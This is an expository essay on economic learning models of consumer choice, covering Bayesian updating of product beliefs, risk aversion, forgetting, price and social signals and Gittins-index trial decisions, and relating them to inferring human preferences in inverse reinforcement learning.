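# Estimating the preferences of consumers who are still learning, and what it teaches about inferring human values

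## Why early choices can misstate what a person values

Learning models are statistical models of people who must choose among products, jobs or medicines before they know how good each one is. Economists and marketing researchers fit these models to records of people's choices, usually purchases, to infer what those people want. An analyst who sees a shopper buy brand A instead of brand B would usually conclude that she likes A better. That is reasonable if she knows both brands, but if she has never tried B, her choice also depends on her guess about B, which may be wrong. Learning models were developed to address this problem, which AI researchers also face when they build systems that infer a person's goals from their behavior.

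### Preference, utility and belief

The idea that choices reveal preferences dates from 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without "utility", which most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that consistency conditions on choices alone yield everything the older theory of preference implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices, so an approach meant to eliminate utility became a way to calculate it.

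Utility in this modern sense represents preferences as numbers, with a larger number for the option the person prefers. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from the older notion of utility as pleasure, and gives the simplest rule for inferring preference from choice: X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. The rule comes with a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who picks X when Y is available should never pick Y and reject X from another set containing both.

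A shopper might buy her usual coffee in January, try a different one at a friend's house, and buy that one in February at the same prices. She would fail the test, even though her taste in coffee may not have changed and she may only have learned something about the second coffee.

Nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed, a point philosophers call the argument from belief. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will predict her later choices badly, because she is unlikely to eat another once she has tasted it. Economists mostly look for preferences in order to predict choices they have not yet seen, so the bad prediction matters even if, as a strict defender of revealed preference can argue,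 a "preference" in economics is only a pattern in choices and Sam's spoonful misstates nothing. Beck also notes that the theory of consumer choice usually leaves beliefs out, because it assumes that consumers have all the relevant information about their options. That assumption is probably harmless for table salt, but it can hardly be true for a product that came out last week.

### The logit model

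Shoppers do not buy the same thing every time, so an analyst needs a model that yields probabilities. The standard one is the multinomial logit, which Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s, drawing, as he recalled in ACCESS Magazine, on the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce in psychology. The model splits the value of each option into two parts. One part depends on things the analyst can describe, such as quality and price. The other is random from the analyst's side: a mood or a circumstance that the chooser knows about and the analyst does not. The chooser takes whichever option has the highest total. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve, also called type 1 extreme value), and if the describable parts of A and B are a and b, then the probability of choosing A is

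P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal values give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Analysts use this formula in reverse to infer differences in value from market shares, since the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares equals a − b. The unit of these differences is a convention. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that choice data determine only the product of the model's scale (which is higher when choices are less random) and its coefficients, so practitioners normally set the scale to 1.

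In the algebra, a and b are what the chooser believes the options are worth when she chooses, which may differ from what they are really worth to her. Yet Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) observe in *Learning Models*, a survey of the field, that with few exceptions, work in this tradition has kept the strong assumption that consumers know the attributes of their options perfectly.

### A new brand that is better than people expect

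A small example shows how large an error the assumption can cause. Everyone knows that a familiar brand has quality 1. A new brand has a true quality of 1.5, which is the average quality it delivers to the consumer. She has never tried it. Her prior belief about its quality, before she has any evidence, has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, which measures how unsure she is.

Using the brand once does not reveal its true quality, because experiences vary around that quality. Let this experience variance also be 1. Ching and colleagues suggest that experiences may vary because units of the product differ, because a cleaning product works on most stains but fails on one, or because the same cereal tastes better on some days than on others. After each use, the consumer combines her prior with her experience to form a posterior belief, whose mean is her perceived quality. Learning models usually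 assume that she does this by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to more precise evidence. Here a single use is as precise as the prior, so the first use moves her perceived quality halfway from 0.5 towards the quality she experienced.

Suppose the two brands cost the same, and the consumer is myopic (she places no value on what a purchase would teach her) and risk-neutral (uncertainty itself does not put her off). Before she has any experience, she buys the new brand with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38.

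An analyst who sees a 38% share and assumes consumers have full information takes the logarithm of 0.38/0.62 and gets −0.5. The analyst concludes that the new brand is worth 0.5 less to consumers than the familiar one, when it is actually worth 0.5 more. The error of 1 unit equals the distance between the true quality and the prior mean. A larger sample of first-time buyers would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

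If the consumer's experiences are average ones, each delivering 1.5, her choices come right slowly:

| Past uses of the new brand | Perceived quality | Probability of buying it | Advantage inferred under full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.57 | +0.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 0.62 | +0.5 |

These probabilities use the mean perceived quality at each stage. Individual consumers' perceptions vary around that mean because some are luckier than others, but averaging over this variation changes the figures in the table very little (by about 0.003 after four uses). Luck can matter a good deal for an individual, though. A consumer whose first use delivers −0.5, two standard deviations below the average, has a perceived quality of 0 and a purchase probability of 0.27. She then buys the new brand less often than before she tried it, so she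 is slower to collect the evidence that would correct her perception.

Mixing experienced buyers into the data helps, but the estimate can still have the wrong sign. If the data contain equal numbers of choices by consumers who have used the new brand zero, one and four times, its pooled share is 0.48, and the analyst infers a disadvantage of 0.06. The sign is still wrong, although two thirds of the choices come from people who have used the brand.

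The analyst can also overestimate the new brand's advantage. If a lavish launch campaign had left consumers with a prior mean of 2.5, the new brand would start with a share of 0.82, and the analyst would estimate its advantage at three times the true figure.

Both simplifying assumptions about the consumer matter too. Ching and colleagues point out that a forward-looking consumer, who considers what she will learn from a purchase, will pay a premium for an unfamiliar product, whereas a risk-averse one will pay a premium for a familiar product. A first purchase can therefore reflect expectations, curiosity and caution as well as taste. Economists ordinarily measure consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond the price they pay, by the area under the demand curve. Ching and colleagues conclude that this no longer works when consumers are learning, because an advertisement can shift the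 curve by changing what people believe about a product without changing what the product does for them.

### Describing behaviour and explaining it

A cautious analyst might only record how often people with different purchase histories buy each brand, without interpreting the shares. Economists call such a descriptive model "reduced-form". A structural model has parameters for tastes, beliefs and constraints, so the analyst can change one and calculate what people would then do.

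The case for a structural model is clearest where history offers no precedent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data could not show how people would respond to a much lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated a structural model of car ownership and trading under the existing tax, then used it to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could leave most Danes better off while raising more revenue from cars and cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

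In the brand example, the corresponding question might be what would happen if the manufacturer posted everyone a free sample. If no one has done this before, a record of first purchases alone can't be used to forecast the result. The full-information logit predicts that the sample would change nothing, because it assumes consumers already know what is in the packet. The learning model predicts that the purchase probability would rise from 0.38 to 0.50. Both are structural models, and they disagree because they make different assumptions about what consumers believe. Having interpretable parameters therefore doesn't ensure that a model has the right ones.

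Economists usually expect that adding structure to a model will worsen its fit to the data. In their survey, Ching, Erdem and Keane report an exception. A learning model that Erdem and Keane published in 1996 fitted purchase records better than a popular descriptive model, which predicted purchases from a weighted average of past ones, with recent purchases counting most. Erdem and Keane are assessing their own work here, so the verdict is not neutral, though others can check the fit. A good fit would show that the model describes purchases well, but it would not by itself establish that consumers hold the beliefs the model attributes to them.

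### Two literatures with one problem

Labour economists wrote the first empirical models of this kind. Jovanovic argued in 1979 that neither a worker nor an employer knows beforehand how productive the worker will be in a given job, and that both learn this gradually while the worker stays. People leave jobs partly because they discover that the match is bad. On this account, a young worker's first job is weak evidence of what work suits them. Robert Miller developed the idea further in 1984.

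Marketing researchers followed in 1988 with two nearly opposite models. Roberts and Urban (1988), in *Modeling Multiattribute Utility, Risk, and Belief Dynamics*, wanted to help manufacturers plan the launch of a new durable product. Their consumers dislike risk and learn from word of mouth, but do not plan ahead. The consumers in the model of Eckstein, Horsky and Raban plan ahead, learn only by buying, and are indifferent to risk. Little work followed for several years, which Ching and colleagues think was probably because these early models relied on strong simplifying assumptions and even simple models were then difficult to estimate. Work resumed after Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, introduced a practical way to estimate a model with foresight, risk aversion, and learning from both use and advertising. From the early 2000s, researchers applied such models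 to prescription drugs, insurance, telephone tariffs, childcare and the choice of fishing grounds.

Computer scientists came to the problem separately. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That reward is easy to specify for chess but not for a task like cleaning a table, so Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, considered how to recover the reward from behaviour that is already optimal. They recognised that more than one reward usually fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for instance, makes any behaviour optimal. Their method and its successors are now used in practice. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

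The two fields developed separately but use much the same mathematics, including the logit formula, which computer scientists call softmax. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of policies, and computer scientists to train machines. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes optimal behaviour, much as the logit model assumes full information, and each assumption lets the observer treat what a person does as a direct guide to what is good for that person.

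*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and gives the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers suit them best. A recommendation system that treated the early viewing as settled taste would make the same mistake as the analyst with the 38% share.

Economists and computer scientists both face two questions. The first is what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning: how good each option is for that person, how good the person currently thinks it is, or only which option the person will settle on. The second is what further assumptions or data the observer needs. First purchases of the new brand are equally consistent with the brand being mediocre and with people underrating it. Later purchases could help distinguish these explanations, and so could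 a survey of what consumers expected. The analyst could also assume that consumers' expectations are correct on average. This requires no extra data, but the assumption is false for this brand.

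## Modelling what the consumer believes

Purchase records do not show what consumers believed, so an analyst has to calculate it from how often each consumer has bought each brand and, in some data sets, which television advertisements she saw. Analysts usually start from the model that Erdem and Keane published in 1996. *Empirical Models of Learning Dynamics* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2015) describes most later work as an extension of that model.

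### From prior to perceived quality

Before she has used a brand, the consumer believes that its true quality comes from a normal distribution with mean m₀ and variance s₀. These starting values may reflect the maker's reputation or what her friends have told her. Each use then gives her an experienced quality x, which equals the true quality plus normal noise with mean zero and variance v (the experience variance). After N uses, Bayes' rule gives her a new variance and a new mean:

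s_N = 1 / (1/s₀ + N/v)

m_N = s_N × [m₀/s₀ + (x₁ + … + x_N)/v]

The first formula gives her perception variance, which measures how uncertain she still is about true quality. It adds up the precision, or inverse variance, of the prior and of every use. The second gives her perceived quality by averaging the prior mean and her experiences, each weighted by its precision.

In the running example both s₀ and v are 1. If the new brand delivers its true quality of 1.5 on average, the formulas give these figures:

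| Uses (N) | Average perceived quality | Perception variance | Spread of perceived quality between consumers (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first use halves the perception variance, while the fifth to ninth uses together remove only another 0.1.

Researchers use normal distributions here mostly for convenience. Ching and colleagues note that few other distributions would give such simple formulas. They also doubt that choices alone could reveal a more complicated distribution, because researchers do not usually observe consumers' experiences directly.

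Advertising is a second kind of signal. Suppose the consumer sees M advertisements, each conveying the true quality plus noise with variance u. Then M/u is added to the sum of precisions, and the sum of the advertisements' messages, divided by u, is added to the terms in the square brackets. If u were 4 in the example, four advertisements with an average message of 1.5 would have the same effect on her beliefs as one average use, giving a perceived quality of 1.0 and a perception variance of 0.5. However, product variability affects the consumer every time she uses the product, whereas noise in the advertisements only slows her learning.

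Ching and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Mehta, Chen and Narasimhan that drops the generous assumption that advertisements are right on average. In this model, advertisements can be biased and can also affect how people interpret their own experience with the product. To separate true quality from this influence, the researchers relied on consumers who hardly watched any commercials.

### Order and luck

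The formulas use the number of signals and their total, but not their dates. Suppose two consumers, Ann and Beth, each use the new brand twice. Ann has a very good experience (2.5) and then a poor one (0.5), and Beth has the same two in reverse order. Both finish with a perceived quality of 1.17 and a perception variance of one third. Unlike the descriptive model that weights recent purchases most heavily, this model does not distinguish a consumer who bought last week from one who bought last year.

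The order can still matter indirectly, because a poor first use tends to delay the second. Between the two uses, Ann perceives the new brand's quality as 1.5 and Beth perceives it as 0.5, so Ann buys it with probability 0.62 on each shopping trip and Beth with probability 0.38.

The last column of the table follows from the same arithmetic. All consumers start with identical priors, so before anyone has used the brand there is no spread at all. After one use, about two thirds of them have perceived qualities between 0.5 and 1.5, purely because some had better luck than others. An analyst looking at their next purchases might well conclude that they have different tastes. The spread then narrows, as luck averages out. (The column describes consumers at their ninth use, whenever that comes. In any particular week, those who have already got that far include more than their share of the lucky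 ones.)

Ching and colleagues find this appealing, since it seems unlikely that people are born with brand preferences. They also explain that disagreement can last because new brands and new shoppers keep arriving, and because someone who already knows several good brands has little reason to try the rest.

### Risk aversion and loyalty

So far uncertainty has not bothered the consumer. Erdem and Keane let it do so by making utility a curved function of experienced quality, so that a bad experience costs her more than an equally good one gains her. With weight w on quality and risk coefficient r, her utility from one use is w(x − rx²), less the cost of the price she pays and plus the random element of the logit model. Since she does not know x in advance, she goes by the expected value, and the quality part of that is

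w × [m − rm² − r(s + v)]

where m is her perceived quality and s her perception variance. The final term penalises two kinds of risk. The experience variance v remains however often she uses the brand, but s shrinks with use, and so a brand becomes more attractive to her as she gets to know it, even if it turns out to be no better than she expected.

The 2015 survey also gives another version, constant absolute risk aversion, which is easier to calculate with. Under it, she values an uncertain quality as highly as a certain quality of m − (r/2)(s + v). Suppose r = 1 and two new brands both have a true quality of 0.5, exactly what she expected. The shop has run out of one, so she buys the other and uses it four times with average results. Her perceived quality is still 0.5 for both, but her perception variance is 0.2 for the brand she has used and 1 for the one she hasn't. The difference is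 worth 0.4 units of quality to her. At equal prices, and leaving aside the random element, she will keep buying the brand she knows unless she comes to expect the other to be at least 0.4 better. If her neighbour has the same tastes but found that brand out of stock, he will be loyal to the other one, even though neither of them has had a bad experience.

Risk aversion also delays the discovery of better products. In the main example, a risk-neutral consumer values the new brand as highly as the familiar one after one average use, while a consumer with r = 1 needs two.

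Actual shoppers seem to behave somewhat like this. Detergent buyers avoided unfamiliar brands for this reason, according to the estimates in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product* (Erdem, Keane and Sun, 2008) gives more detailed evidence on ketchup. It fitted a learning model to the purchases of 250 American households and assumed that none of them had a built-in taste for any brand. The households fell into two types, which differed only in their concern for price, quality and risk. Hunt's made up 17% of purchases overall, but households that had bought it last time bought it again 53% of the time. The model produced a repeat rate of 55%, which fell to 26% when the researchers removed learning from use.

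They also found that learning can stall. Between weeks 17 and 51, the average perception variance for Del Monte, a less popular brand, fell only from 0.167 to 0.157, because few households switched to it and so few learned much about it. This is fairly good evidence that learning can generate loyalty, but weaker evidence that it does in practice, since the model did not include habit or stockpiling, which might have explained some of the same repeat purchases. Curiosity about unfamiliar brands also works against loyalty in a forward-looking consumer.

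### Memory and attention

The formulas assume that consumers never forget. This is probably harmless for products bought often, such as milk, but less so for those bought seasonally, such as sun cream. Mehta, Rajiv and Srinivasan (2004), in *Role of Forgetting in Memory-Based Choice Decisions*, assume that people recall their earlier evaluations with noise. Forgetting grows with time but at a declining rate, so a consumer forgets more in her first month away from a brand than in her sixth. In the example, a consumer who has used the new brand four times has a perception variance of 0.2. If her recollection adds noise with a variance of 0.3, her uncertainty returns to 0.5, its level after one use. If she is risk averse, her loyalty to the brand also weakens.

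When a model includes forgetting, the analyst can no longer summarise a consumer's uncertainty by counting her purchases, because their dates also matter. Ching and colleagues explain that researchers who model forgetting have therefore had to assume that consumers do not plan ahead, since a planning problem with so much history is too difficult to solve. A modeller has to judge whether leaving out forgetting or planning does less harm. Including forgetting seems better where purchases are far apart, and including planning where people buy often and have many brands still to try.

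Imperfect memory might also explain some of the randomness in choice. In *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) study people who base each decision on a few past experiences, recalled at random. They show that if these people's behaviour settles down, it resembles a random utility model, the family that includes the logit. Variation that an analyst attributes to passing moods could therefore come from which experiences people happened to recall.

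People may also give some experiences too much weight. Camacho, Donkers and Stremersch (2011), in *Predictably Non-Bayesian*, used records of asthma prescriptions to study how doctors learned about a new drug from their patients. The paper's model adds a parameter for the extra weight doctors gave to patients they had just switched to a clinically equivalent treatment. Camacho (2011), in *Health and Marketing*, reports that these patients were 7 to 10 times as salient in doctors' memories as patients who only refilled a prescription.

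A weight of this size can reverse a doctor's judgement. Suppose a doctor has the same prior about a new drug as our consumer has about the new brand, and hears from nine patients. Eight refill and each report 1.75, while one switches and reports −0.5, so the average is 1.5. With equal weights, the doctor's perceived quality is 1.4, above a familiar drug's quality of 1. If the switching patient counts eight times, perceived quality falls to 0.62, well below the familiar drug. The reports are invented, but Camacho and colleagues found that uneven weighting slowed both learning and adoption of the new treatment.

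Giving extra weight to a patient who switches would be good Bayesian practice if that patient really were more informative, but a factor of seven seems hard to defend when the treatments are clinically equivalent. A modeller can estimate unequal weights only if the data show the type of each signal. Prescription records show who switched, but a supermarket's records do not show which bowl of cereal a shopper ate on her birthday.

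### When news makes people less sure

In the basic model, every signal reduces the perception variance, whatever its content. A consumer who finds a piece of glass in her jam would lower her estimate of the jam's quality but become more certain of that estimate. It seems odd that she should feel better informed about what the next jar will be like.

The problem arises because the model assumes that the consumer knows how variable the product is. Zhao, Zhao and Helsen (2011), in *Consumer Learning in a Turbulent Market Environment*, relaxed this assumption to study a food scare. In June 1996, Kraft withdrew its peanut butter from shops across Australia after a salmonella warning. The contamination affected only its smaller brand, Eta, but the company also recalled the Kraft brand, whose market share fell from 67% to zero in under two weeks.

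In their model, consumers learn about both a brand's average quality and the precision of their experiences with it. An experience close to what they expected reassures them on both counts, but a shocking one suggests that the product is less consistent than they thought. To see how this works, give our consumer the same starting values as before, but make her somewhat unsure about the experience variance (in the researchers' notation, τ = 1, α = 3 and β = 2). If her first experience differs from her expectation by d, her perception variance becomes

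(2 + d²/4) / 5.

An ordinary surprise of 1 reduces it from 1 to 0.45. A surprise of 5 raises it to 1.65, although the basic model would still have cut it to 0.5. At a surprise of about 3.5, it stays at 1.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the model on the purchases of 262 households over 121 weeks, and it fitted much better than the standard learning model (a log marginal likelihood of −13,357, against −14,225). Part of the gain came from letting confidence fade. Without fading, the log marginal likelihood was −13,572. They estimated that a consumer loses about 0.5% of her confidence each week, so a year without any news would raise her perception variance by about 28%.

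They also found that consumers treated the recall as a noisier guide to Kraft's quality than trying a jar themselves, with roughly seven times the variance. Kraft, which had the most consistent product, later recovered about four fifths of its earlier share of choices in the sample, and Eta about two thirds. The researchers also allowed tastes to change, and estimated that shoppers became more averse to risk and less concerned about price during the crisis. Avoiding peanut butter because of uncertainty about its quality looks much like avoiding it because of a new dislike of risk, so I would trust the overall fit more than the exact division between the two.

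Modelling what consumers believe makes sense after a recall, a change of recipe or another event that gives people reason to doubt what they thought they knew. It is unnecessary for most products in most years.

### Learning from related products

Experience with one product can teach a consumer about another. Tülin Erdem's 1998 study of toothpaste and toothbrushes found that people who used a brand in one category revised their opinion of that brand in the other. Erdem later pointed out that without this effect, a shared brand name could not be a credible sign of quality, because a firm would lose nothing by putting a good name on a bad product.

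To include it, the modeller lets the consumer believe that the two qualities are related, with covariance c. After she uses the first product, her perceived quality for the second changes by

c / (s + v) × (experienced quality − expected quality),

where s and v are the variances for the first product. Suppose our new brand also sells a second product, about which she has the same prior, and c is 0.5. One average use of the first product raises its perceived quality from 0.5 to 1.0. It also raises the second product's from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the perception variance there from 1 to 0.875, though she has never tried it. The transfer works for bad news as well. Ching and colleagues report from Erdem's study that a badly received toothpaste could damage a toothbrush brand.

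An analyst who ignored such transfers could easily misread a latecomer's success. The anti-cholesterol drug Lipitor overtook long-established rivals within six quarters, before any clinical trial had shown directly that it reduced heart disease. According to Ching and Lim, whose work Ching and colleagues summarise, doctors knew Lipitor was especially good at lowering cholesterol and had seen trials of similar drugs in which lower cholesterol meant less heart disease, so they inferred that Lipitor would reduce it too. Such correlated beliefs are worth modelling wherever buyers can recognise that products share a name, an ingredient or a mechanism.

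### Learning from prices

Price normally enters a model of choice only as a cost. But a shopper who believes that better brands charge more can also treat it as evidence. In the ketchup study, Erdem and colleagues assume that she uses each week's price to estimate a brand's usual price, and uses that to estimate its quality. When the logarithm of the price differs from what she expected, she revises her perceived quality by that difference multiplied by

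φs / (φ²s + a + b).

Here φ is the rate at which log prices rise with quality, a is the variance in brands' usual prices that is unrelated to quality, and b is the variance of weekly prices around the usual one. The expression is zero when s is zero, because someone who already knows the product has nothing to learn from its price.

A brand that often cuts its prices can lead shoppers to think its quality is lower. Erdem and colleagues simulated a permanent 10% price cut by Heinz and found that its sales would rise by 26%, compared with 32% if shoppers did not take the lower price as a sign of lower quality. An analyst who overlooked this effect would think shoppers cared less about money than they do. When the simulated cut lasted one week, Heinz's sales rose by 33% and then fell below normal for several weeks, even though shoppers in the model could not stockpile ketchup.

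Ketchup suits this assumption unusually well, since Heinz had the highest price, the most advertising and the best rating from *Consumer Reports*. The researchers also let the frequency of advertising act as a sign of quality. Removing price as a signal worsened the model's fit by 159 log-likelihood points, compared with 206 for use experience, 148 for advertising frequency and 114 for advertising content. The researchers mention that price and advertising do not consistently go together in other product categories. Where expensive products are no better than cheap ones, consumers who know this have no reason to infer quality from price.

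### Learning from other people

Consumers can learn from one another's experiences. In Ching's model of generic drugs, which the 2015 survey describes, doctors share reports from a fraction of all patients. The more patients take a drug, the faster everyone learns about it. If 90 patients took a drug like our new brand and one in ten of their reports reached the doctors, a single period would reduce the perception variance from 1 to 0.1. Because all the doctors see the same reports, their opinions no longer diverge through chance differences in experience. This makes the model practical when the analyst has only total sales, but poorly suited to studying why individuals disagree.

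People often see only what others chose. Zhang's 2010 study concerns patients waiting for a kidney transplant. When the first patient in the queue declines a kidney, the second can infer that the first received a discouraging signal about it, but not how discouraging. Suppose both patients have our consumer's prior, signals have a noise variance of 1, and the first patient accepts only if the signal is at least 0.5. If the second patient could see that the signal was 0.4, her perceived quality would fall from 0.5 to 0.45. If she knows only that the first patient refused, she has to allow for much worse signals, and her perceived quality falls to −0.06. She then combines this with her own signal. Patients further down the queue may see several refusals, whose effects accumulate. In Zhang's model, people who see only choices adopt a product more slowly than people who share everything they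 know.

Reviews partly reflect a product's quality, but they also reflect who bought it and what those buyers expected. Liu and Ishihara found that a 20% discount on advance orders of video games would raise immediate profits but reduce later ones, because the discount attracts less enthusiastic buyers, who write worse reviews.

### Learning about products and learning about oneself

All these consumers know their own tastes but are unsure about the product. Often, consumers know the product but are unsure about their tastes. For example, a label can tell someone exactly how hot a sauce is, but not whether she likes it that hot. The film viewer who settles on thrillers has likewise learned about himself as much as about films. Ching and colleagues point out that learning about products and learning about tastes are equivalent problems as long as utility is linear in both attributes and tastes.

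Suppose the value of a sauce to a consumer is wA, where A is its heat and w is how much she likes heat. One consumer knows that her w is 1 but is unsure of A, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Another knows from the label that A is 2 but is unsure of w, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Both consumers' beliefs about the value wA have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. If each use gives them equally noisy evidence about that value, their beliefs about it will change in the same way, and they will buy the sauce with the same probabilities. We could therefore never tell from their purchases of that sauce which consumer was learning about its heat and which was learning how much she likes heat.

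A consumer's response to a second hot sauce may not show whether the first taught her about her own taste or only about that sauce. If she discovered that she likes heat, she should be keener on every hot sauce. Discovering that one sauce is hot tells her nothing about the others unless she believes that the sauces' qualities are related, in which case the covariance formula above produces the same transfer. In a model by Dickstein, doctors learn about their patients' preferences, and after one drug goes badly they may avoid others that share its attributes. A suitable set of correlated beliefs about the drugs would have the same effect.

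The equivalence fails when utility is curved. In Erdem and Keane's formula, w multiplies every term involving quality, so only its average affects expected utility, and being unsure of w does not make a consumer worse off. Uncertainty about quality does lower her expected utility, through the risk term. Two shoppers could therefore expect equal enjoyment from an average jar and be equally unsure how much they would enjoy it, but only the one who was unsure of the product's quality would pay extra for a brand she already knew.

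## Modelling how far ahead the consumer plans

A myopic consumer whose choices contained no random element would buy the familiar brand on every trip, because she knows its quality is 1 and expects only 0.5 from the new brand. She would never discover her mistake. A forward-looking consumer might try the new brand anyway, because a good experience would change what she buys afterwards. If she does, an analyst has to decide how much of the purchase to attribute to liking and how much to curiosity, and the answer depends on how far ahead she plans.

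### What one trial is worth

Suppose the consumer is risk-neutral, prices are equal and her tastes do not vary from trip to trip. If she tries the new brand once, she gives up 0.5 in expected quality on that purchase. Her perceived quality of the new brand will then move halfway from 0.5 towards whatever she experiences. Her prior implies that this updated perceived quality is normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. There is a 24% chance that it will be above 1, in which case she switches, and its average lead over the familiar brand is then 0.42. Otherwise she goes back to the familiar brand and loses nothing more. Multiplying 0.24 by 0.42 gives an expected gain of about 0.10 on each later purchase.

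Five later purchases would bring in 0.499, which is just short of the cost, so the trial pays only if she expects to make at least six. This ignores discounting and anything she might learn from a second or third use. Counting the further learning lowers the requirement from six to five. Other changes matter more:

| Situation | Expected gain per later purchase | Later purchases needed |
|---|---|---|
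| As above | 0.10 | 6 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 between purchases | 0.10 before discounting | 8 |
| Experience variance of 4 instead of 1 | 0.03 | 17 |
| Prior variance of 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.001 | about 500 |

With a discount factor below about 0.83, no number of later purchases would be enough. The consumer in the last row is fairly sure that the new brand is poor, and for practical purposes she will never try it. A forward-looking consumer should also ignore a limited edition that will disappear after three purchases, even if she would try the same product as a permanent line, whereas a myopic consumer would treat the two alike.

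Economists express this reasoning through a value function, V, which is the most utility the consumer can expect from now on, given what she currently believes and provided she chooses well from here. If I stands for her present beliefs, I′ for her beliefs after the purchase and β for the discount factor, then at purchase t

V_t(I) = max over brands j of { expected utility of j now + β × E[V_{t+1}(I′) | I, j] }.

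The gain from trial is how much larger the second term is if she buys the new brand than if she buys the familiar one. She buys the new brand if its perceived quality plus the gain from trial exceeds the quality of the familiar brand. In the example, with ten later purchases and no further learning, the gain is about 1.0. The new brand is then worth 1.5 to her, so she would try it even at a price premium equivalent to almost 0.5 units of quality.

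The gain from trial cannot be negative, because the consumer can ignore what she learns and be no worse off than before. In the example, the better option is worth 1.10 on average after a trial and 1 without one. Ching and colleagues add that information can help even when it confirms that the new brand is worse, since she then knows how large a discount would justify buying it. The result assumes that she interprets her experiences correctly. Someone who trusts misleading advertisements can be worse off for having seen them.

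All these figures come from the consumer's own beliefs, which are too pessimistic. The trial would in fact give her 1.5 on average, more than the familiar brand, so she would lose nothing on average by trying the product. Planning well does not correct a mistaken prior, so a consumer who plans well can still decide never to buy a good product if her opinion of it is low enough.

### Solving the problem backwards

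To calculate the value function, an analyst usually starts from the last purchase and works backward, a method called backward induction. On the last trip the consumer has no future purchases to consider, so she buys whichever brand seems better, and the value of the trip is the larger of 1 and her perceived quality of the new brand. One trip earlier, buying the familiar brand is worth 1 now and 1 later, or 2 in total. Buying the new brand is worth 0.5 now and an average of 1.10 later, or 1.60, so she stays with the familiar one. The analyst repeats this step for each earlier trip, using the values just calculated, until reaching the first purchase.

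At each step, the analyst must calculate the value of every set of beliefs the consumer might hold by then. Perceived quality can take any value, so the analyst approximates it with a grid. *Learning from Experience, Simply* (Lin, Zhang and Hauser, 2014) gives an example with ten possible values for the mean of each belief and ten for its variance. That makes 100 states for one brand and 100⁶, or a trillion, for six. A finer grid or more brands would soon put the calculation beyond any computer, and shoppers could not plausibly do it in their heads.

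Most economists who keep the full planning problem solve it approximately. Erdem and Keane used a method that Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin published in 1994. The analyst estimates the values of a sample of belief states by simulating many possible outcomes for each, then fits a regression to those estimates to predict the values of the remaining states. This made models with several brands practical, but Lin and colleagues point out that without the exact solution for comparison, nobody knows how much the approximation affects the estimated preferences.

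One version of the problem, called the multi-armed bandit after a row of slot machines with unknown odds, can be solved exactly brand by brand. John Gittins and D. Jones found the first simple solution in 1974. For each brand, the consumer imagines choosing between that brand and a fixed reward that she could have on every future trip. The brand's Gittins index is the reward at which she would be indifferent. Her best plan is always to buy the brand with the highest index.

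In the example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and no end to her purchases, the new brand starts with an index of about 1.5, the sum of its perceived quality of 0.5 and a bonus of about 1.0 for what she might learn. The familiar brand's index is 1, because she has nothing to learn about it, so she tries the new one. After one average use, the new brand's perceived quality is 1.0 and the bonus is about 0.63. After four, its perceived quality is 1.3 and the bonus is about 0.33. The index barely changes between the first use and the fourth, because the rise in perceived quality offsets the fall in the bonus.

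The theorem requires that nothing about a brand changes while the consumer is not buying it, and that she learns nothing about one brand by using another. The price promotions and advertisements that supermarkets run every week violate the first condition, as do the random shifts in taste that the logit model assumes. The second fails when using a toothpaste changes people's opinion of a toothbrush. Ching and colleagues note that Eckstein, Horsky and Raban could use the index in 1988 only because they made simplifying assumptions.

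Peter Whittle proposed a more general index in 1988 for cases where unchosen options also change. It does not guarantee the best plan, and for some problems it is not well defined. Lin and colleagues proved that it is well defined for the standard learning model with random tastes and changing prices, as long as the brands are independent. A consumer choosing among six brands then needs 100 states for each brand, or 600 in all. In simulations with two brands and 50 purchases, the index rule produced as much utility as a near-optimal solution, within statistical error, and the near-optimal solution took 600 times as long to compute.

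### Rationally giving up on the better brand

A consumer who plans perfectly may still never settle on the best brand. After one use of the new brand, its perceived quality varies between consumers around an average of 1.0, so half of them still rank it below the familiar brand, although it is better by 0.5. Most of these consumers should try it again, because they are still uncertain about its quality. But the bonus for learning has fallen to about 0.63, so for anyone who perceives the new brand's quality as below 0.37, its index is now under 1, and she goes back to the familiar brand. She then learns nothing more about the new brand, so its index stays where it is and she never returns to it.

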